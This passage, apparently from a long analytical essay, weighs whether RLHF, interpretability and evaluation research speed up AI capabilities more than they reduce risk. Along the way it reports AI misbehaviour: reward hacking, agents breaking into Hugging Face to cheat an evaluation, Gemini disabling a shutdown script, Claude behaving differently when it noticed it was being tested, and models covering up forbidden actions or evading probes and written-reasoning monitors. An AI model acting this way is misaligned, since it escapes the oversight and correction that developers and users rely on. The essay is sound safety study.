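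Researchers have since simplified RLHF. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. One of them, Direct Preference Optimization, adjusts the language model directly to make the answers people chose more likely than the ones they rejected. People's judgments seem harder to replace than the reinforcement learning, and companies had commercial reasons to collect those judgments anyway.

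Habryka found further evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft gave some users a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened people. One observer guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training and no RLHF. Habryka accepted the guess and concluded that RLHF had made the difference in whether a company could sell its chatbot. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, Sydney's failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

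The guess about Sydney's training may have been wrong, and Sydney had other problems. Text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did, even though neither used reinforcement learning, so Microsoft may simply have trained Sydney badly. Sydney could also read web pages, and some users planted text online to provoke it. Even so, Habryka's example shows why average quality may be the wrong measure. If RLHF improves typical answers slightly but prevents many of the worst ones, a company worried about its reputation may release a product it would otherwise have withheld.

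Christiano and several others attributed more of ChatGPT's success to its being free and easy to use. OpenAI had already offered developers GPT-3.5 models that could follow instructions, and the public had shown little interest. Schulman's interview partly supports this, since he thought that adding a chat interface to an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning would have got "decently close" to ChatGPT. But the chat format also gave labellers a clearer task and made the model better at identifying gaps in its knowledge.

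If ChatGPT needed both RLHF and chat to succeed, removing either would have prevented the whole effect, and crediting each with all of it would count it twice. An equal split gives RLHF half, which is the lowest share Habryka would accept. Half seems rather high for the work of the early RLHF researchers, because other methods could have come close and other people would probably have developed RLHF eventually. Habryka reasonably replied to the last point that he saw no company focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF for itself, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. He also argued that Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up AI.

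### What has RLHF done for safety?

InstructGPT invented facts in 21 percent of answers on tasks where it should have used only the text supplied, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. These benefits matter to users but are little evidence about the risk of a global catastrophe. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually does what users ask even when this could cause harm. For example, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic.

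RLHF has also let researchers study problems they could previously only predict. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization models against the same reward model, optimizing each more strongly than the last. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries people liked less. Safety researchers had long expected this kind of reward hacking, and this was an early measurement of it in language models. The result supports Christiano's claim that researchers learn more from building a system than from arguing about it.

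Some methods for supervising stronger AI build on RLHF. OpenAI used it to train models to summarise whole books, and people can't easily check those summaries without reading the book. Process supervision also depends on a reward model trained on human judgments, although that model judges each step of a solution. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, replaces many of the human comparisons with comparisons an AI model makes using written principles. These methods could all help people supervise systems that know more than they do, but success on books or maths problems is only indirect evidence that the methods would work on an AI system trying to deceive its supervisors.

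By 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to train models on much more than human preferences. DeepSeek's R1, released that January, learned much of its reasoning from maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek still used reward models based on human preferences to make R1's answers helpful and harmless. RLHF's share of training in 2026 is harder to judge because the leading companies publish few details of their methods.

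This change could add to RLHF's spillover. According to Schulman, OpenAI's main reinforcement learning project in 2022 was its instruction-following work. The people and software from that project may have made it easier to train reasoning models later, a possible speedup that neither Christiano nor Habryka included in their 2023 estimates. But reinforcement learning is an old field, and companies had strong reasons to combine it with language models even without RLHF.

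Many of RLHF's failures come from rewarding what people approve of. The 2020 reward model was biased towards longer summaries. InstructGPT hedged too much, probably because OpenAI had told labellers to reward humility. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

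More capable systems could fail in the same way with worse results. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano described an AI system that learns to seek high ratings in general. Once it is powerful enough, it might get them by deceiving its supervisors or taking control of the rating process. Another system might be deceptively aligned and behave well only during training. RLHF alone would reward both systems as long as their behaviour looked good. Schulman, too, thought current methods might be insufficient for higher-stakes uses.

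Some critics say RLHF makes matters worse because it trains models to be polite, which hides such problems. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of an AI system misleading its supervisors. He also doubts that companies without RLHF would look for deeper solutions, and expects they would use other superficial fixes. That seems plausible, because companies were already rushing to make chatbots presentable.

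The method can also help people do harm on purpose. Stiennon and colleagues warned that someone could use it to train a model to manipulate people's beliefs. Christiano accepts the broader concern that making AI do what its operators want makes it more useful to authoritarian rulers, who currently depend on the cooperation of many people. He still considers alignment work worthwhile because he cares so much about the risk of AI taking control from humans. Someone who worries more about misuse could accept all of his estimates of acceleration and reach the opposite conclusion.

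### What would RLHF need to achieve?

To put these estimates into the payback model, suppose the work began in 2017, its first safety benefit came with InstructGPT in 2022, and dangerous AI arrives in 2030. The lag is then 5 years and the method is in use for 8. As before, assume that each day of acceleration raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points. The table shows the change in that probability for three invented values of the yearly benefit, b. A plus sign means RLHF has raised the risk overall. The payback year assumes the middle value of b.

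| Estimate of acceleration | Days | Payback year | b = 0.001 | b = 0.01 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work | 3 | 2023 | +0.007 | −0.065 | −0.785 |
| ChatGPT's release, according to Christiano | 7–28 | 2025–2036 | +0.027 to +0.132 | −0.045 to +0.060 | −0.765 to −0.660 |
| Half of ChatGPT's effect, according to Habryka | 28–56 | 2036–2050 | +0.132 to +0.272 | +0.060 to +0.200 | −0.660 to −0.520 |
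| All of ChatGPT's effect, according to Habryka | 56–112 | 2050–2078 | +0.272 to +0.552 | +0.200 to +0.480 | −0.520 to −0.240 |

With the middle value, RLHF did more good than harm if it brought dangerous AI forward by less than 16 days, so the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka matters a great deal. With the lowest value, RLHF did more harm than good even if it brought dangerous AI forward by only three days. With the highest, it did more good than harm even if it caused all 16 weeks of acceleration in Habryka's upper estimate.

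The result therefore depends mainly on the yearly benefit, b. Habryka's highest estimate of the acceleration, 16 weeks, is 37 times the three days used for Christiano's, but b could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and Habryka and Christiano hardly discussed it. If the probability of catastrophe would otherwise be 20 percent, RLHF would have to lower it by 0.56 percentage points, or slightly less than 3 percent of the risk, to make up for 16 weeks of acceleration. Someone who thinks that later methods of controlling AI depend on RLHF could easily believe it lowers the risk that much. Someone who expects RLHF to fail on any system more capable than its supervisors would put the reduction near zero.

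Christiano acknowledges that if training AI on human evaluations can't work for powerful systems, most of the benefits he claims aren't real. He thinks it might work, partly because nobody knows how far beyond human ability AI can go before the serious difficulties begin. In the 2023 interview he guessed that alignment work significantly reduces the risk of an AI takeover before it speeds AI up by a year. At 0.005 points a day, a year of acceleration adds about 1.8 points of risk, so he seems to expect a large benefit from alignment research as a whole, though he gave no separate figure for RLHF.

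He also argued that if faster progress were bad only because it left less time for alignment research, alignment research could never do net harm by speeding AI up. The argument holds if all alignment research is equally useful. But a method that helps a little with dangerous AI and a lot with products could still leave less time to develop better methods. Habryka's side fears RLHF has done this.

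The table credits the early researchers with all 8 years of use. If others would have developed RLHF two years later, as Christiano's defence suggests they might have, the credit falls to two years. At the middle value of b, two years of use lowers the risk by 0.02 points, which offsets 4 days of acceleration, so Christiano's "few days" would be close to the limit. To offset Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, each year of the head start would have to lower the risk by 0.14 to 0.28 points, at least 14 times the middle value.

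## Do interpretability tools help safety more than capabilities?

RLHF made language models much more useful as soon as companies put it into products. Interpretability has so far had a smaller effect on both safety and capabilities. Its researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and try to work out what they mean. If they succeed, people could use that knowledge to check whether a model is deceiving them, or to build a better model.

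### Finding and fixing faults

The simplest way interpretability tools can improve a model is by helping researchers find out why it goes wrong. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a tool that turns activations into readable text helped researchers find the training data that caused this. Fixing the problem improved the product but probably didn't reduce catastrophic risk.

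Other repairs are harder to classify. Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools, studied Olmo 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which publishes all of its training data. Training on pairs of better and worse answers had made Olmo more capable, but also more willing to help with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged the model to comply with such a request. It then tested changes to the data that might restore the safeguard while keeping the general gains. The same method can predict changes in behaviour before a full training run, including ones nobody would think to test for, such as Olmo's increased willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

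Restoring Olmo's safeguard improves safety. But a developer that can do this can also keep a capability gain that it might otherwise have given up or released later.

Tools for detecting reward hacking also serve both safety and capabilities. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies this kind of cheating, and probes that detect it. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one piece of information from a model's activations. People worried about catastrophe want such probes because a model that cheats on tests may also cheat its supervisors. Companies have another reason to want them, since a model that earns rewards by cheating learns less of the task.

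### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

Understanding a network can also suggest a better design for the next one. The best-documented case began with a discovery about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Tamsin Okoro" and later reaches the word "Tamsin" again. If we treat each name as one token, the model predicts "Okoro" in three steps:

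1. A head in an early layer records, at each token, which token came before it. The position of "Okoro" now holds the information that "Tamsin" preceded it.
2. At the second "Tamsin", the induction head searches for a position with that information and finds "Okoro".
3. The head raises the probability that "Okoro" comes next.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that induction heads might account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Models develop these heads rather suddenly, early in training, and get better at using context at about the same time.

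Other people were trying to replace attention because it compares every token with every other, so the compute it needs grows with n², where n is the length of the text. State space models instead carry a running summary of the text forward, and the compute needed by the versions at that time grew roughly with n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, n² rises 10,000-fold and n log n only about 167-fold, but state space models were worse than attention at language.

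Researchers used Anthropic's work on induction heads to investigate why state space models did worse than transformers on language. They gave small models artificial tasks of the sort that induction heads solve, and found that existing state space models had trouble recalling earlier tokens and comparing tokens across a text. They designed a layer called H3 to do both, and published it in December 2022. H3 matched attention on the artificial tasks and came close to it on ordinary text, and a small model that combined H3 with two attention layers did slightly better than a transformer. Hyena, which followed in early 2023, built on H3 and also cited the induction heads paper. Its layer ran about 100 times as fast as a highly optimized version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens.

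Some safety researchers saw this as proof that interpretability could speed up AI. Lawrence Chan, who works on alignment, replied in 2023 that designers had credited interpretability before, but that, as far as he knew, none of the resulting advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping once the networks get large enough. He did not find this entirely reassuring. Because so few advances last, each failure is weak evidence about the next attempt, and one success could matter a great deal.

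Chan's reply needs updating. The main building block of Mamba, a state space model from December 2023, is based partly on H3's, and Mamba's designers again tested it on an induction task. By 2025 NVIDIA and IBM had released language models that combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers. Three quarters of the layers in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next use a method that grew out of attempts to improve Mamba's successor. Evo 2, a leading model of DNA, is based on a descendant of Hyena. The companies with the strongest language models do not publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether Chan's claim still holds for those models.

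The influence of induction heads on these later models is easy to exaggerate. Research on state space models was already under way by 2020, companies had obvious reasons to want models that process long texts at lower cost, and similar tests of recall existed before Anthropic's paper. Without the paper, H3's designers might well have found the same weakness a few months later. If so, the paper probably brought dangerous AI forward by a few days at most.

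One critic in the 2023 discussion thought that interpretability was probably harmful overall. The critic argued that any advance can serve either capabilities or alignment, but capabilities will benefit first because they are easier to improve and far more people work on them. Interpretability has rarely improved capabilities, but this is no defence, because it has improved alignment just as rarely.

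Another participant's answer to the critic's first point seems good. One more way to improve capabilities adds little if there are already many easy ones, but a single workable way to align a powerful system is worth a lot if there are hardly any. In the payback model, a capability insight would then mostly replace something others would soon have found, while an alignment insight may replace nothing. The critic's second point is harder to answer because it depends on how useful interpretability has since become for safety.

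### Training on a model's own activations

Since 2025, some researchers have begun using interpretability during training as well as to study finished networks. Goodfire compares ordinary training to "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket" and wants to guide the process instead.

Its best-documented attempt concerns hallucinations, the false claims that language models make with confidence. Training a model to stop is difficult because checking is slow. A computer can mark the answer to a maths problem at once, but someone has to look up a claim about a historical figure. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, got around this by using signals inside the model, which can indicate that a claim is doubtful even as the model makes it. Their method works as follows:

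1. Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, answers questions that call for many facts. A stronger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labels the claims as true or false.
2. Probes learn to predict these labels from the activations.
3. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards.

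On 999 questions kept back for testing, the full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma and did no worse on standard benchmarks. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text prevent later mistakes | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fix individual claims | 13 |

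Someone who used the trained model without the probes would get only the first 10 points. Much of the second part needs no training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that just inserting corrections as the untrained Gemma wrote gave a reduction of about 25 points. The full result also depends on generating 32 versions of each correction and choosing the one the probes score highest.

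The savings may matter more than the accuracy. Training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini and web search as the judge.

This is a fairly good result by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, because Gemma learned to withdraw or correct doubtful claims while its general benchmark scores stayed about the same. But companies also want models that make fewer false claims, and Goodfire expects the technique to work on other tasks that take a lot of work to mark. Reinforcement learning has advanced fastest in maths and programming, where marking is easy. If probes could provide an easy reward for other tasks, the capability spillover could be large, though nobody has yet shown that they can do this for harder tasks.

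Goodfire has already used a model's internals for a purpose that has little to do with safety. According to its *Understand and debug your AI model*, feedback based on those internals helped an AI system for designing materials produce about 30 percent more viable candidates with the desired properties.

Training a model on the output of interpretability tools may also make the tools less reliable. If developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects a bad thought, the model may learn to represent the same thought in a form the probe misses. The forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* mentions this practice by its widely used name, "the Most Forbidden Technique", and discusses whether Goodfire is managing the risk properly. An estimate of a project's harm should include this damage as well as c × Δ.

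As a precaution, Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy reads the text that the trained model writes, so the trained model can't raise its score by rearranging its own activations. After training, the probes worked equally well on the trained model. That is encouraging, but a few hundred steps of training on factual claims is a mild test. A more capable model might find false text that still produces the activations the probes reward in the frozen copy.

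One researcher, replying to *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, suggests that connecting interpretability to rewards could be very helpful in some kinds of AI, and gives human compassion as a model. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's own founders agreed that the current techniques are immature and probably should not be used on frontier models yet.

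Interpretability has also begun to attract a lot of money. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models' alignment and safeguards from inside the company. The demand seems to have come from a safety problem, but the money could also support tools that make models better at designing materials. It is therefore hard to say how much of it would help safety and how much would help capabilities.

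### The turn to short-term work

While Goodfire was moving interpretability into training, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were changing their minds about what the field is for. Both had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, explaining their behaviour in terms of parts people can understand. In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had turned to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter for the safety of powerful AI and measuring progress with tests on current models.

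*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 percent of the time in Anthropic's existing safety tests, but it had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern in its activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They did this without anything close to a full account of how the model works.

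The team's own experience supported this. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, with only a few active at any time. It judged them mainly by how accurately the features reproduced the original activations, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. It learned more from practical tests. The team had expected probes built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, and on the whole they didn't. Sparse autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal, but the team decided they did not justify so much of the field's effort.

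Sometimes the best method used no interpretability tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied. Anyone can read written reasoning, so interpretability's yearly benefit, b, is only its improvement over that baseline.

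Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning may be getting less effective, which would make interpretability more valuable. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people will need some way to read their activations.

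Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, are an attempt to describe a model's activations in plain words. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to include information the second copy can use. The reward doesn't require the text to be true.

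Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its researchers had given a hidden motive. The motive explained dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI or human investigator without access to the training data would have to infer the motive from the model itself. Auditors using the method found it 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors without the method, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is a big improvement, but auditors using the method still usually failed, and Anthropic describes the test as a toy model of the real problem.

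The explanations can also be wrong. They sometimes mention details that aren't in the text the model was reading, and a false statement about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the explanations and tries to confirm them in other ways. It has used the tool in its safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

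On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's team described a shift much like DeepMind's. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He mentions the decline of written reasoning, as well as recent cases in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at such moments. Some of Anthropic's monitors are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence. The team still does some basic research.

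### A shorter lag, and what it costs

In the payback model, this change mostly affects the lag. The invented project described earlier brings dangerous AI forward by 5 days, then lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points for each year of use. With a lag of 6 to 18 months, its payback time is 3 to 4 years. Suppose an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer networks causes the same acceleration but takes 8 years, then gives five times the yearly benefit. Its payback time is 8.5 years, and no benefit, however large, could bring that below the 8-year lag. If the attempt has only a one-in-five chance of working, its average yearly benefit is the same as the short project's, and its payback time is 10.5 years.

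This comparison probably overstates the value of the short-term work, because it assumes that a tool keeps lowering the risk every year. A monitor built for 2026 models may not work on later models that represent things differently. If the short project's tool lasts only two years, it lowers the risk by 0.02 points in total, which never offsets the 0.025 points of harm from the acceleration. Teams can avoid this by updating their tools or by working on methods that carry over to new models.

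The shift may also change the spillovers into capabilities. A team that investigates faults in current products will often improve them quickly. A team that tries to understand transformers in general is less likely to help with next month's release but more likely to inspire a new architecture like H3.

Critics of the shift say it gives up the most valuable kind of research. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin planning only work that would prove useful within ten years. Another replies that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. A third says this kind of curiosity was also a main driver of AI progress, so encouraging more of it could do harm.

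DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and thinks some of the field should keep doing it. But it argues that the next researcher should probably move towards practical problems, because so many people already prefer undirected work. This argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, because as large teams move to practical problems, less long-term work remains and each person still doing it becomes more valuable.

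*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, raises a different objection. If researchers have to beat simpler methods on a measurable task, the projects that survive will be those that improved the score, whether or not anyone understood the model better. The post gives natural language autoencoders as an example, since nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the explanation. The objection seems right if the goal is to understand the model. It matters less to someone who only wants a warning that a model may be hiding something, provided they can check the warning another way.

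How much the world loses if long-term work shrinks depends on whether that work could ever succeed, and researchers disagree widely about that. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in a post that networks may be much easier to understand than people had thought. He re-examined a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. Researchers had taken such neurons as a sign that networks mix unrelated ideas, but Cammarata found that this one responded to a V shape that cars and cats share. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. One reinterpreted neuron is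 weak evidence about vastly larger systems. If Hilton's figure is even roughly right, a complete understanding could take a very long time.

### Should researchers publish?

A team can also shorten its payback time by reducing the acceleration it causes, for example by being careful about who sees its results. H3 prompted a debate about this. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that there is no general answer and advised researchers to consider, case by case, how much a result would help alignment and how much it would help capabilities. They recommended publishing widely if the risk of advancing capabilities is low, and first showing the work to a few trusted people and organizations if it is high.

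Hobbhahn and Chan illustrated the test with superposition, in which a network seems to store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. A technique for separating the concepts in one network is probably fairly safe to publish, but a fundamental insight into transformers that made this possible in all of them would be riskier. (One participant in the H3 discussion thought solving superposition would do more harm the further away powerful AI is.) Hobbhahn and Chan also warned against learning too much from experience. A few decisions will probably account for most of the total effect, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm still knows little about the risk of publishing a major one.

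Their test is hard to apply because the safety and capability benefits tend to rise together. A tool that gives insight into a network should help people control it and improve it. Lucius Bushnaq, one of several researchers whose opinions they collected, thought that proper alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected that anyone who understood them that well could also make them far more capable. If he is right, the lack of harm so far mainly shows that interpretability is not yet very good.

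Nate Soares, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI risk, wanted more secrecy. If he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large community whose members shared interpretability research freely with each other and with no one else. They would promise not to use it to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. Another participant, who admired Anthropic's research on transformers but thought publishing it had been "pretty harmful", imagined a more modest version, with most results kept within a single research group. This person also considered a private forum with approved readers and legal agreements, but could not quite picture it working.

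Neel Nanda, who later led DeepMind's turn to pragmatic work, replied that barriers to sharing would damage the field. He wanted interpretability to become a large academic subject, which means admitting people who are excited about capabilities, and he thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard. He also thought that persuading capability researchers to switch to interpretability would be a gain. He still wanted researchers to ask whether a result would directly help someone build better models without helping anyone understand them. But he cared more about which projects people choose, because he thought a team whose result is too harmful to publish would usually have done better to work on something else.

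Stephen Casper, another of the researchers they asked, made the same point about choosing projects. He added that many methods for making networks easier to understand also make them perform worse, and that researchers should be especially willing to publish those methods. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon likewise recommend choosing subtopics of interpretability that offer more safety for a given risk of advancing capabilities. The critic who considered the field harmful would have researchers study the values that models acquire, arguing that general research on transformers mostly produces findings useful for capabilities. Choosing a safer subject has an advantage over secrecy because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise.

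In the payback model, secrecy can shorten a project's payback time but still make the project less beneficial. Suppose the invented project, with its original lag of 2 years, shares its method with a small group instead of publishing it. This reduces the acceleration from 5 days to 1, but so few people improve the method that its yearly benefit falls from 0.01 points to 0.0025. The payback time drops from 4.5 years to 4. But if dangerous AI arrives in year 10, the project lowers the risk by only 0.015 points, compared with 0.055 if the team had published.

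The answer changes if publication would have brought dangerous AI forward by 20 days. Publishing would then raise the risk by 0.02 points overall, while sharing the result only with the small group would leave the risk unchanged, assuming that still cut the acceleration by four fifths. So Nanda's policy seems right for most interpretability results, which have small spillovers and need many people to develop them. Soares's policy seems right for the rare result that could lead to a much better architecture. Researchers would have to recognise such a result before publishing it, which can be hard, since the induction heads paper did not appear to offer a way to replace attention.

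Much of the leading interpretability research now takes place at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also train frontier models. If one of these companies kept a result secret, rivals and outside safety researchers wouldn't have access to it, but the company's own model developers would. To prevent them from using it to advance capabilities, the company would also need the second half of Soares's proposal, a commitment not to use the result to make its own models more capable.

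## Does testing AI systems make them advance faster?

An interpretability team can sometimes limit how much its work speeds up AI capabilities by keeping a result private. Evaluation researchers are less able to do this, because a test usually reduces risk only if people outside the team see the result and act on it. The same result can also help developers improve their models or persuade investors to pay for bigger ones. Most of the evidence shows that people have used tests in these ways, but it is much harder to find out whether AI advanced faster as a result.

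### Benchmarks as targets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to decide which of two versions of the same model is better, and they advertise high scores when they release a model.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, in August 2024. A model gets a description of each bug and the unfixed code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. AI developers soon began reporting their scores with each new model. OpenAI also tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, so the benchmark had a safety use as well as a commercial one.

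Benchmark scores can rise faster than models improve at real work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it examined could recall some of the original repairs or task descriptions, which must have been in the training data. In one task, the hidden checks required a setting that wasn't in the description, but GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes.

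OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that one of its earlier models often failed, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4 percent). Those flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that had not already seen the answers could hardly have scored much above 84 percent. The best score was already 80.9 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results in February 2026, 18 months after publishing the benchmark.

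METR, a non-profit that studies how dangerous AI systems could become, examined repairs that recent AI agents wrote for the same benchmark. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the checks.

A poor target could even slow AI down slightly by leading developers to work on the wrong things. But OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress at first, and a developer with a good signal can probably improve its models faster than one without. This effect is hard to estimate because all the leading companies use benchmarks, so there is no leading company without them to compare against.

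### From tests to training environments

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score each attempt, and a benchmark already has both. Developers call this combination an environment. A talk published by AI Engineer (2025), which runs conferences for software developers, describes a public hub where people share environments. Some are benchmarks that contributors have adapted for training with new data or examples.

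One job at OpenAI combines testing AI models with advancing their capabilities. *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, a February 2026 job advertisement, seeks someone to build environments that measure models and push them to their limits. It lists SWE-bench Verified among the earlier work of people in this role, and places the job in a team "where new model capabilities get made". It also says the team's work would guide decisions about training, safety and product launches.

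This is good evidence that evaluation skills are useful for building capabilities, but weaker evidence that safety researchers' tests make much difference, because companies spend so much on their own environments. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. METR's David Rein estimates in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that paying people to attempt METR's main set of tasks cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Designing the tasks cost more, according to Rein, but the total was probably still a tiny fraction of a leading company's budget.

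### FrontierMath and Mechanize

Epoch AI measures and forecasts AI progress, and both safety researchers and people who want faster progress use its work. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for the project. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not even to email each other about the problems. It also said that most of them seemed to believe only Epoch would have the answers.

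Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch holds back so that it can test models independently. Epoch can publish results for any company's model but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

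OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the benchmark's problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A company could keep that promise and still benefit, for instance by using the scores to choose between two training methods. The advantage over rivals without the problems would probably be small, since a company with OpenAI's resources could have hired mathematicians to write similar ones. OpenAI had access to a valuable test, but one would need to know which decisions the scores changed to show that it sped up the company's research.

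In April 2025, three of Epoch's staff left to found Mechanize. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that one of them, Tamay Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch in 2022. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, the company builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn to do office work, starting with software development. It aims to automate all work as quickly as possible.

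This is clear evidence of people moving from evaluation to capabilities. Critics thought it especially bad because Epoch had received money from funders concerned about AI safety. But the founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, and might well have started an AI company without working at Epoch. Their years there probably taught them which abilities AI lacked and how to test for them. If that experience helped them start six months sooner, Epoch contributed six months of Mechanize's effect to the spillover, minus what other sellers of environments would have supplied in that time.

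In the argument that followed, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and that on balance he supports faster AI development. He added that his colleagues hold a range of views. A funder who wants evaluation research to reduce risk should therefore ask evaluators what they hope will happen, as well as what they plan to measure.

### METR's graph

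In March 2025, METR published a graph of how AI's ability to complete long tasks had grown since 2019. It pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. If k is 1, the model succeeds a third of the time at tasks twice that long. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 15 minutes.

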